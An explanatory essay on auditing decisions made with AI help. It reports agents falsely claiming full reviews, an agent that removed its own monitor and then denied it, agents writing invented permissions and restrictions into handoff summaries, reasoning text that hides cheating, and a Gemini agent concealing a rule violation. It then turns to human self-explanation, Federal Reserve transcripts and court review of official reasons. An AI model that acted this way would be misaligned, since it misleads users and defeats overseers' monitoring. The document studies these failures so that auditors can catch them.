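Leaving something out is a fault when the reader will take silence to mean that the work is complete. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested for this by asking agents to review sets of files, for example for security problems in a billing service. They ran 12 models on up to five such tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Every set of files was small enough for the model to hold at once. The test of whether an agent had read a file was lenient, requiring only one line that appeared nowhere else.

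Even so, the agents left at least one file completely unread in 68% of the runs. These are the reports from those incomplete reviews:

| What the agent told the user | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| It had reviewed everything | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 27.5% |
| It had not read every file | 19.6% |

The researchers count the top two rows, about 80%, as misleading. They had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

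In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers required some agents to share the work with subagents, other AI agents that the main agent directs. The agents with subagents covered more of the files, but their incomplete reviews were still mostly misleading.

The 68% and 80% figures probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. But an auditor is likely to meet similarly demanding tasks, since people hand over large, tedious reviews to avoid doing them. If a council asks an agent to read 300 objections to a road scheme and the agent reports that it has considered them all, someone should check that text from all 300 appears in the log.

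An agent can also deny something it did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent moving a program to a new setup had removed the software that monitored it, to match an example it was copying. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent then falsely told the user it had not removed the monitor. The agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" and was still investigating whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

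Whatever the cause, the user could not have learned the truth by asking the agent, but comparing the code before and after the session would have revealed it.

### Summaries that an agent writes for itself

A long session can exceed the amount of text a model can work with at once. Many agents then write a handoff summary, often one that no person reads, and continue from it after dropping most of the earlier history.

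Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether agents invent rules in these summaries. The tasks were synthetic office and coding jobs, each with a definitive list of what the agent was allowed to do. In the main follow-up set, two AI readers checked the summaries that a simple program had flagged as suspicious. They confirmed the following:

| Model | Summaries | Restriction nobody gave | Permission nobody gave |
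|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the summaries that the program hadn't flagged. When people checked a sample from an earlier set, they also found more invented rules than the AI readers had.

In one case, a manager, Ben Mehta, approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval. The agent wrote in its summary that Mehta had approved the change on one condition. To test whether such sentences affect later work, Chu restarted the next stage several times from the same point, using either the original summary or one in which neutral filler replaced the false permission. With the filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. The effect of invented restrictions was less clear, and the test planned in advance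 found no significant difference.

These are small models on artificial tasks, and larger ones may behave differently. But the problem also occurs in larger models. Chu cites an OpenAI report on summaries that two of its models wrote during training. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's for containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

Even a low rate adds up over a long project. If each summary independently had a 1.3% chance of containing a false permission, a project with 20 handoffs would have a 23% chance of at least one.

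A false record of permission is an especially bad error for an auditor trying to establish who made a decision. The later part of the transcript would contain a statement that somebody had approved the change, and the agent's actions would be consistent with it. The auditor could expose the error only by finding the original message, so an archive has to include both the summary the agent continued from and the history it dropped.

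Better instructions can prevent some of these errors. Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" with an explanation that only the rules or the user's request could make approval necessary. In a large test on new tasks, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The new wording did not significantly change how often agents acted without permission.

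### Summaries of other people's work

An AI that summarises a paper, a consultation or a meeting isn't describing its own conduct, and a person can check the summary against the source. Accuracy varies a lot with the task.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries of research papers by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated findings more broadly than the scientists had, even when asked to be accurate. Three did this in 26% to 73% of cases. For example, a finding about the patients in one trial might become a claim about patients in general. In the retry case, a summary with this fault might turn "96% of September's rescued charges" into "96% of failed charges".

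Error rates in clinical notes can be much lower. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences of AI-written notes, and an omission rate of 3.45%. These rates are per sentence, so a 30-sentence note would have about a one-in-three chance of containing invented content if errors were independent. The figures pool 18 versions of the system, some worse than the final one.

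AI-written meeting records can also lose qualifications. Those in the GADR study, for example, presented a tentative idea as settled. The Idaho researchers similarly remarked that AI summaries obscured some of their agents' decisions. Short qualifications such as "in September" or "if the processor agrees" are easy to drop, but an auditor may need them.

Early research on AI-written ADRs tested a different task. In *Can LLMs Generate Architectural Design Decisions?* (2024), Dhar, Vaidhyanathan and Varma gave language models the context section of existing records and had them write the decision. GPT-4 produced relevant decisions but fell short of human authors. This ability may be useful for getting suggestions, but it is a hazard in a record, because a model that is good at working out what a team would sensibly have decided can fill a gap with a convincing decision the team never made.

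An AI drafting an ADR should therefore work from a transcript or meeting notes, and leave a field blank if the source doesn't contain the answer. In the retry case, it could fill in the new limit, the new timeout and the September figures from the log. It would have no source for the single retry that the engineer discussed by phone, or for what the engineer believed about the processor. If the AI made up a fluent sentence about either, the engineer would have to notice.

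### Whether reasoning text gives the real reasons

Self-reports mostly describe what an agent did. An auditor who wants to know why it did so may turn to the reasoning text.

Researchers can test a model's reasoning text by planting an influence and checking whether the text mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text referred to the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still a good test.

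The engineer's remark that three retries was probably right was a hint of this kind. At entry 23 the agent reasons only about the timeout, but an auditor can't conclude from this that the remark didn't influence its advice.

Newer models have not solved the problem, and it seems to be worse in one of them. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's tests found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models. Monitorability here means how well a reader of the reasoning text can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in The Stack, is that Astra often writes less and leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and that its reasoning text is more often nearly empty. The decrease accompanies a growing ability to do tasks without first writing out the steps.

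These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports in its safety overview of Astra that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. An auditor of an ordinary session need not assume that the agent was hiding anything, but the agent may still leave no explanation if it can do the task without writing out its reasoning.

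Many products also show users only a summary of the reasoning text. The very short reasoning entries in SWE-chat are probably such summaries. The median entry is as long as the sentence "Let me check how the retry limit is set." A summary can introduce errors, and an auditor who has only the summary can't check it against the original. An organisation that plans to rely on reasoning text should find out which version its tools save.

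Training can make a model less candid in its written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, and it learned to go on cheating without mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a similar effect that Google caused by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving much better than it was.

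OpenAI also graded reasoning text by accident while training several models, but its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability. It could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still tries to avoid grading reasoning text because it expects that enough of this pressure would reduce monitorability. An outside auditor will rarely know whether a developer has made this mistake with the model in question.

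Reasoning text can still be more accurate than what the agent tells the user. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a Gemini 3 agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning text, the agent recognised a clear rule and a way to comply with it, then decided to break the rule and conceal this from the user. Its final message hid the violation, and someone who read only that message would have had no reason to suspect anything. This is a single setup, but it shows why an auditor should want the reasoning text even though it is often incomplete.

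### What the auditor can rely on

The action log is the strongest evidence in a transcript of what an agent did, because the agent doesn't write it. The AI's own words are better treated as claims to check. What counts as a check depends on the claim:

| Claim by the agent | What the auditor should look for |
|---|---|
| "I ran the tests" | The command that started them |
| "All tests pass" | The output of a full run made after the last edit |
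| "I reviewed every file" | Text from every file in the log, not just a list of file names |
| "The change has approval" | The approver's own message, and no later withdrawal |
| "I chose five seconds so that the checkout page wouldn't time out" | Repeated runs with a different checkout limit, to see whether the choice changes |

Log entries can establish every claim in the table except the last, because a log records actions but not their causes.

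Action logs have weaknesses too, because an agent chooses which commands to run and so partly decides what the log will contain. Yang and colleagues examined a session in which the agent ran a code checker but filtered the output to little more than a summary line. The agent reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error. The log was accurate, but the filter had removed any warnings before they reached it. Smyth and colleagues mention that agents have also occasionally faked tool calls, so the logging software should run somewhere the agent can't interfere with it.

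An AI's admissions deserve more weight than its reassurances. If an agent writes that it skipped a file or is about to break a rule, the auditor has good reason to investigate, because neither training nor the user's approval gives the agent much incentive to invent a fault. The auditor learns very little from the absence of such an admission. Entry 23 in the retry case is useful in the same way. The auditor can't be sure that the arithmetic drove the choice of five seconds, but can check the sum against the settings and see that the agent considered how long the customer would wait and wrote nothing about how long the processor might take.

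## How people explain their decisions and how being recorded changes them

The engineer's reasons need checking as well as the agent's. The first decision record gives September's data as the reason for choosing three retries, although the engineer had named three before seeing any data. This may be an honest mistake. People can be wrong about why they chose something, and psychologists have argued for about fifty years over how often this happens.

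An auditor may want to know whether the stated reasons for a decision are good, or whether they led to it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) points out that a good justification need not match the actual reasons. For example, three retries may be the right limit even if the engineer copied it from the refunds team. A sound justification is enough for an auditor deciding whether to keep the limit. To decide how far to trust the engineer's next record, the auditor also needs to know whether this one was honest and accurate.

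### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the classic case for doubting people's explanations of their decisions. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

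Another study they describe is closer to the retry case. Sixty students guessed how people at their university had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some of them first learned how one particular person had behaved. This strongly influenced their guesses about some experiments but not others, yet they said each time that they had relied on it moderately. An engineer who started from the refunds team's figure of three might also be unable to say how much it mattered.

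Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would. Such explanations are right when the real cause is obvious and plausible. September's data is a very plausible reason for a retry limit, so if this theory is correct, the engineer might cite it whether or not it influenced the decision.

The researchers admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also suggested that shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and put off choosing until they had seen the later ones. Someone who said the last pair seemed best may therefore have described the comparison correctly without knowing how the order affected it. Critics added that the theory never defined the mental processes it said people couldn't report. A reanalysis of one related study found clear evidence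 that people had some access to their own mental processes.

Newer experiments give a more favourable picture of how well people can explain their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but 0.57 when people chose between films.

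People might have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered making. To test this, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers did worse, which suggests that the people who chose knew something their choices didn't reveal. But accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits measured predicted who would do well.

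These results are compatible with the older ones, because the features of the homes were on the screen and the researchers had told people to pay attention to how they chose, while the shoppers had no reason to think about position. A decision record is therefore probably more reliable about the relative importance of factors the author consciously weighed than about influences such as a first suggestion or the order of the options. The engineer could probably say truthfully that lost sales mattered more than load on the processor, but the transcript is a better place to look for the influence of the refunds team.

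### Reasons for choices that people never made

In some experiments, researchers ask people to explain the opposite of what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it.

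People noticed 13% of the 354 photograph swaps at once, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned later. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped photographs as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices. Some of those reasons described features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010) found it with jam and tea too. People noticed no more than half of the swaps even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) reports that when researchers described the face experiment to participants, the vast majority were confident that they would have noticed the swaps.

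But people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer with 41 people, swapping eight of each person's choices between photographs. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When they were later told about the trick and asked which choices it had affected, they identified 84% of the swaps and rarely named choices that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't reported, a sign of surprise or arousal. In a second experiment, with 23 people and photographs of faces, about a quarter of the swaps went unreported both during the task and afterwards.

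Some people had kept quiet about the swaps because they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others because they thought the swaps were part of the experiment. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. So people probably know more about their choices than the original results suggest.

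This is only partly reassuring for an auditor. Of the ten people in the first computer experiment who never objected, eight said they had knowingly given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. They gave these false explanations because the situation seemed to call for them. A compulsory "reasons" box on a form could lead an engineer to do the same.

### Explaining a choice that an AI proposed

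In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people read pairs of AI answers and pick the better one. Four times per person, the page asking for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They detected 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One person, after choosing between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

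These people had little at stake and the answers were unfamiliar, so the rate should be much lower for an engineer's own project. Nine who never objected had also noticed the swap, since they described it in a questionnaire afterwards. But the set-up resembles a common shortcut in which an AI drafts the decision record and the engineer signs it. The engineer would surely object to a wrong retry limit, but might accept a sensible reason that had never crossed their mind. It would be safer for the engineer to write down the choice and the main reason before seeing the draft.

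An AI can also accept a false account of its own choice. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of the models almost always corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 1.5% of the time in that condition, but 51.7% when its earlier message contained only the choice. These are mostly older models, but an auditor who questions an AI about a past decision should still give it the transcript and avoid suggesting the answer.

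People also lose track of which contributions were theirs. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could remember the source of ideas and of the text that developed them. They did worst when one came from a person and the other from an AI. When only the idea came from the AI, the odds of correctly remembering who wrote the text were 65% lower than for wholly human work. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would then be right about 76% of the time. Participants also overestimated their accuracy.

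In the retry decision, the engineer suggested the limit and the agent chose the timeout. By January, the engineer might remember proposing both. The part of a decision record that describes the AI's contribution should therefore come from the transcript, or at least be written on the day of the decision.

People misidentified what influenced their thinking long before AI. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by turning a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had also seen a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited that one instead.

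*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) looked at the reasons people gave after an AI agent had tried to persuade them, for example to make a donation. Most of the reasons were personal or practical, such as a habit of giving, and fewer mentioned the AI. The AI may have had little influence, or people may not have recognised or admitted its influence. Researchers can't tell which from written reasons alone and would have to compare the choices of people who had and hadn't talked to the AI.

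### When having to justify a decision improves it

Even if people's reasons are unreliable evidence, having to give them might improve the decision. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, helps only under fairly narrow conditions. People think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached the decision.

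Other conditions produce worse thinking. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend themselves. In an experiment that Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger published in 1989, accountable people considered more opposing arguments if they wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, but became more defensive if they stated the position first.

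The timing of a decision record therefore affects how candid it is. An engineer who writes one before releasing the change can still act on a doubt, such as not knowing how quickly the payment processor responds. After customers have paid twice, recording the same doubt would mean admitting fault, so the engineer has good reason to leave it out. A team lead who wants candid records should also avoid announcing a preferred answer in advance.

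It also matters whether the auditor will judge the outcome or the process. For example, the auditor could ask whether the new settings caused double charges, which is about the outcome, or whether the engineer checked the response times, which is about the process. Outcomes alone are a poor guide to how well a single decision was made, since careful decisions can turn out badly and careless ones can turn out well. Early experiments mostly found that people made better judgements when they expected to answer for the process.

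A larger study, published by Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues in 2017, complicated this. More than a thousand people forecast world events in a ten-month tournament. Those held accountable for their accuracy forecast more accurately than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for methods led people to share more useful knowledge, and accountability for both kept some of each advantage. Accountability for accuracy probably worked better because forecasters learn fairly soon whether they were right. Many engineering and policy decisions happen only once and have no clear result for years, so an auditor can often judge only the process. If a record contains a prediction, such as three lost payments a day, the auditor can also check whether it was right.

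*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) provides the closest evidence on AI advice. Students in a data science course wrote short research proposals, and an AI offered each student eight revisions. The researchers had deliberately made four of these bad. One, for example, cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fake references. The researchers randomly assigned some students to only accept or reject each revision and others to also justify each decision in writing. The comparison covered 129 students.

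| Share of suggestions accepted | Without justification | With justification |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

This is a large improvement for such a small requirement, and it didn't come from students simply rejecting more advice of every kind. But they still accepted two-fifths of the bad advice. Many of their justifications were also superficial, so a written reason can be weak evidence of how someone thought, even if having to write it made them think better. The experiment also can't show whether the reasons themselves helped or whether any task that slowed students down would have done the same.

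Some teachers in Australia already use a similar rule. According to Tao and colleagues, they require students to keep a "decision log" explaining in 50 to 75 words why they accepted or rejected each piece of AI output. Requiring entries for every small edit in a coding session would probably produce boilerplate within a week, which is another reason to reserve written records for choices with serious consequences.

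### The Federal Reserve transcripts

People account for a decision in a short record, while a transcript exposes everything they said on the way to it. The best evidence on how this exposure affects people comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later agreed to publish new ones, each after a five-year delay.

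Greenspan warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" because members would no longer test half-formed ideas. Researchers could check this by comparing transcripts of the same people speaking before and after they knew the public would read their words.

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares how 19 members spoke before and after the 1993 change. In the two main parts of each meeting, members described the state of the economy, usually from prepared remarks, and then debated what to do about interest rates after Greenspan had stated a view. In the policy debate after 1993, the average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions per meeting, but spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers, which made the debate more like a series of prepared speeches.

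The economy changed during those years too, which could have altered the discussion. The researchers therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members had more of their reputation still to make, so publication should have affected them more. For each measure, such as how many numbers a member used, they fitted an equation of this form:

measure = member's usual level + meeting's level + a × experience + b × (experience × after 1993)

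The last term is the important one. It measures whether the gap between newer and more experienced members changed after they learned about the transcripts. For numbers used in the economic discussion, b was −0.21 per year of experience. A member with 20 years less experience than a colleague therefore used about four more numbers per meeting than the earlier gap would predict, when the average before 1993 had been about eight. The table shows how newer members changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience, as a percentage of the average before 1993:

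| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy debate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | 48% more | 78% more |
| Statements | No clear change | 34% fewer |
| Questions | No clear change | 52% fewer |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |

The researchers see two effects on newer members, which they call discipline and conformity. Newer members prepared better and brought more data and new topics to the economic discussion, but they also became more cautious in the policy debate. There, they spoke up less often, kept to the topics their colleagues raised, and were slightly less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. The researchers found no similar pattern when they ran the same test on earlier meetings, as if the change had happened in 1990.

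To see which effect was stronger, the researchers measured whether the topics a member raised predicted what colleagues would talk about later. The newer members became more influential by this measure, including with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. This is reasonable, but colleagues can take up a topic without learning anything from it, and they didn't test whether the committee set interest rates better.

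Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had reached a gloomier conclusion in 2008, when they compared the three years on either side of the change and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman. Gardner and Woolley object that disagreement was already low and fell only slightly. New members were also more moderate, and Greenspan may have worked harder to get agreement. Using Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent, Hansen and colleagues found no significant difference between newer and more experienced members.

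Gardner and Woolley studied reasoning instead of dissent. In every transcript from 1978 to 2007, they counted the sentences containing words and phrases that people use when they argue from reasons. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% afterwards, but the rise had begun around August 1987, when Greenspan became chairman. After controlling for who was chairman, economic conditions and other factors, they found no significant effect of publication. Members avoided informal language at first, but this largely wore off.

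Their method can't distinguish good reasoning from bad, because someone reading out a poor argument uses many of the same words. They also found no change in how often one speaker gave way to another, whereas Hansen and colleagues found fewer statements and questions in the policy debate. The studies covered different periods and parts of the meetings, which may explain the difference. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that publication changed how members spoke, particularly newer members. The evidence that publication damaged their reasoning is weak, and a good chair may have mattered more than the recording.

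### From a committee room to a chatbot

A committee member who asks a naive question risks looking foolish to colleagues who will vote on the same decision. Someone typing to a chatbot can try out bad ideas with little risk, because the chatbot has no vote and no opinion that could affect their career. Recording could reduce candour more in chatbot conversations than in committee meetings, because there may be more candour to lose. Lee Spell's request in Kingsland for wording that didn't sound as if the city had broken the law was revealing partly because he probably didn't expect a journalist to read it.

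The committee's words also stay private for five years, by which time the decision is usually no longer sensitive, whereas an employer that stores chats may be able to read them the same afternoon. An engineer who knows this might prepare more carefully, as the committee members did, or might avoid asking a question that reveals ignorance. Not asking would be expensive if the question was whether a late approval could charge a customer twice. A company could reduce this risk by opening transcripts only for a defined audit or complaint and by promising not to use them to rate employees.

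Employees can also avoid being recorded much more easily than the committee could, by switching off a chatbot's history or opening a personal account on a phone. Federal rules and the committee's own practice kept most of its business in formal meetings, although Greenspan visited other Washington-based members one by one beforehand to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the Washington-based members and found stronger effects, so these private talks don't seem to explain their results.

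The evidence that people do this because their chats are kept is only indirect. Developers told Scarlett they felt embarrassed, but that doesn't prove they would hide anything, and the students whose chats were missing from the RECAP study may simply have preferred ChatGPT.

An organisation that starts keeping chats could look for the effect by introducing the policy in some teams a few months before others. It could then compare how much the teams use the approved tool and survey staff anonymously about their use of personal accounts. If recorded use falls but people report using AI as much as before, the archive is missing some of the sessions an auditor would most want to see.

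## How courts test official reasons against the papers behind them

Judges often have to decide whether to believe a public body's stated reason for a decision. They start with a short document, such as a memo or letter, and compare it with the papers behind it. Over the past eighty years or so, US courts have worked out when the short document is enough, when to demand more papers and when to question the officials. Since 2025, they have also had to deal with officials who used chatbots.

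The law requires agencies to give reasons partly so that people can challenge their decisions. Someone who has lost a grant can't tell whether it is worth suing without knowing why they lost it. Courts need the reasons too, because their job is to check that an agency acted lawfully and sensibly, not to choose the policy. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs most US federal agencies, requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency therefore has to show that it looked at the relevant facts and explain how they led to its decision.

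### When US courts look behind the stated reason

*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) concerned an order by the US stock-market regulator that stopped the managers of a utility company from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation. The regulator had relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the order. In court, the regulator offered a better argument based on its own experience of the industry. The justices refused to consider it, because a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The regulator then made the same decision again for the new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. An agency can therefore still reach the result it wants, but it has to adopt the reasons itself rather than have its lawyers supply them later.

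*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a plan to build a motorway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed the transport secretary to approve it only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. He approved it without explaining why no other route was suitable, and the government defended the decision with sworn statements prepared after the lawsuit began. The Supreme Court called these statements post hoc rationalisations and sent the case back for review on the full administrative record, the papers before the secretary when he made his decision.

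Courts are much more reluctant to question officials about what they were thinking. *Overton Park* allows such questioning if the agency left no explanation. If it left one, the challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court had said that lawyers should never have questioned the agriculture secretary about how thoroughly he studied the record. This reluctance comes mostly from respect for another branch of government, but the lost testimony is less valuable than it might seem, since people's later accounts of their own reasons can be unreliable.

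### The census citizenship question

The main modern example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask everyone about citizenship. Census Bureau staff expected this to discourage some non-citizens from responding, and several states sued because an undercount could cost them federal money. The evidence came out in stages:

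| Evidence | What it added |
|---|---|
| Ross's memo, March 2018 | The Justice Department had asked for the question, to get better data for enforcing the Voting Rights Act |
| First administrative record, June 2018 | The department's letter of request and the Census Bureau's analyses, which fitted the memo |
| Supplementary memo, shortly afterwards | Ross had been considering the question since early 2017, and his staff had asked the Justice Department whether it would request it |
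| More than 12,000 further pages | Staff had first tried to get a request from offices that don't enforce the Voting Rights Act |
| Officials' testimony | Ross's policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question and saw his own task as to "find the best rationale" |

An auditor with only the memo and the first record would have found nothing wrong. Five justices, including Chief Justice John Roberts, held that the choice was reasonable on the evidence Ross had. But Roberts and the other four justices held that the Voting Rights Act reason "seems to have been contrived". Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record suggested that he had the Act in mind. The Justice Department showed interest only after he contacted the attorney general himself, and it later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

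The majority accepted that a new secretary may arrive with a policy in mind, look for support and ask lawyers to find a legal basis, and that an agency may have political reasons it doesn't mention. It objected because the only reason Ross gave didn't seem to explain what he had done. The Court sent the decision back without holding that the question itself was unlawful, and the 2020 census did not include the question.

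Most of the proof came from the emails. The trial judge thought the 12,000 pages were enough to prove the point without any testimony. The U.S. Supreme Court said he had ordered the testimony too early, although the pages later largely justified the order. The challengers got the pages because the government had volunteered the supplementary memo, which gave them much of their reason to say that the record was incomplete.

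Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the case should have ended once the Court found Ross's explanation adequate. The Supreme Court had never struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the agency's sincerity. In his view, the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons. Ross had also changed his plan to use existing government records after hearing from the Census Bureau, which suggests that he was not just pretending to deliberate. Thomas warned that opponents could bring similar accusations against almost any important decision. He gave the example of a 2015 order on internet regulation, which critics said the agency had adopted only because President Obama wanted it.

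Thomas is right that a reason that turns up late can still be sincere, which is also why the order of events couldn't settle the retry case. But the majority also had evidence that staff had gone from office to office looking for someone to make the request. His concern about the burden on officials is harder to dismiss, since even an unsuccessful accusation can keep them in depositions for months. The majority answered that judicial review becomes an "empty ritual" if courts accept made-up reasons. I think that answer is right for a decision that affects the whole country, but the same scrutiny would be excessive for a routine one.

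The engineer's decision record in the retry case would probably pass this test. The engineer had a number in mind from the start, which the Court allows, and asked the agent to check it against data before making the change. The record would look much worse if the transcript showed the engineer asking for any statistic that made three look good.

Thomas also relied on the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. That presumption has since weakened. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) documents the conduct since January 2025 that has led courts to stop applying it.

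### Reasons in Britain and Canada

British courts mainly ask whether the reasons are clear enough to understand. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), the House of Lords said that planning reasons can be brief, but a reader must be able to see why the decision-maker reached the decision and what they concluded on the main disputed points. Anyone challenging a decision must also show that poor reasons caused them real harm. In *Dover v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that cancelled permission for more than 500 homes in a protected landscape, because councillors had rejected their own planning officers' advice without properly explaining why.

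Canada's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Vavilov* (2019), which reviewed an official's decision to cancel the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The court held that judges should begin with the official's reasons and read them alongside the record. They shouldn't fill a gap in those reasons with their own justification, even if the result could be defended.

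These tests have been useful partly because adequate reasons took effort to write. To explain why the officers were wrong, a councillor had to think about their advice. A chatbot can now produce a clear, relevant explanation in seconds, so a well-written statement of reasons is weaker evidence than before that anyone thought the matter through.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The fullest court record of officials using a chatbot concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds research and public projects. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholars and their associations sued in New York, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them in May 2026.

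*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how the Endowment's staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects before two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over. Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that staff had marked "not applicable". For each grant, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with an explanation of under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither official read the applications.

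ChatGPT answered yes for a project about how the plastics industry had persuaded cities to change their building codes. Its explanation mentioned only plastics, city officials and waste, followed by "#DEI". It also answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a book about American women in Paris.

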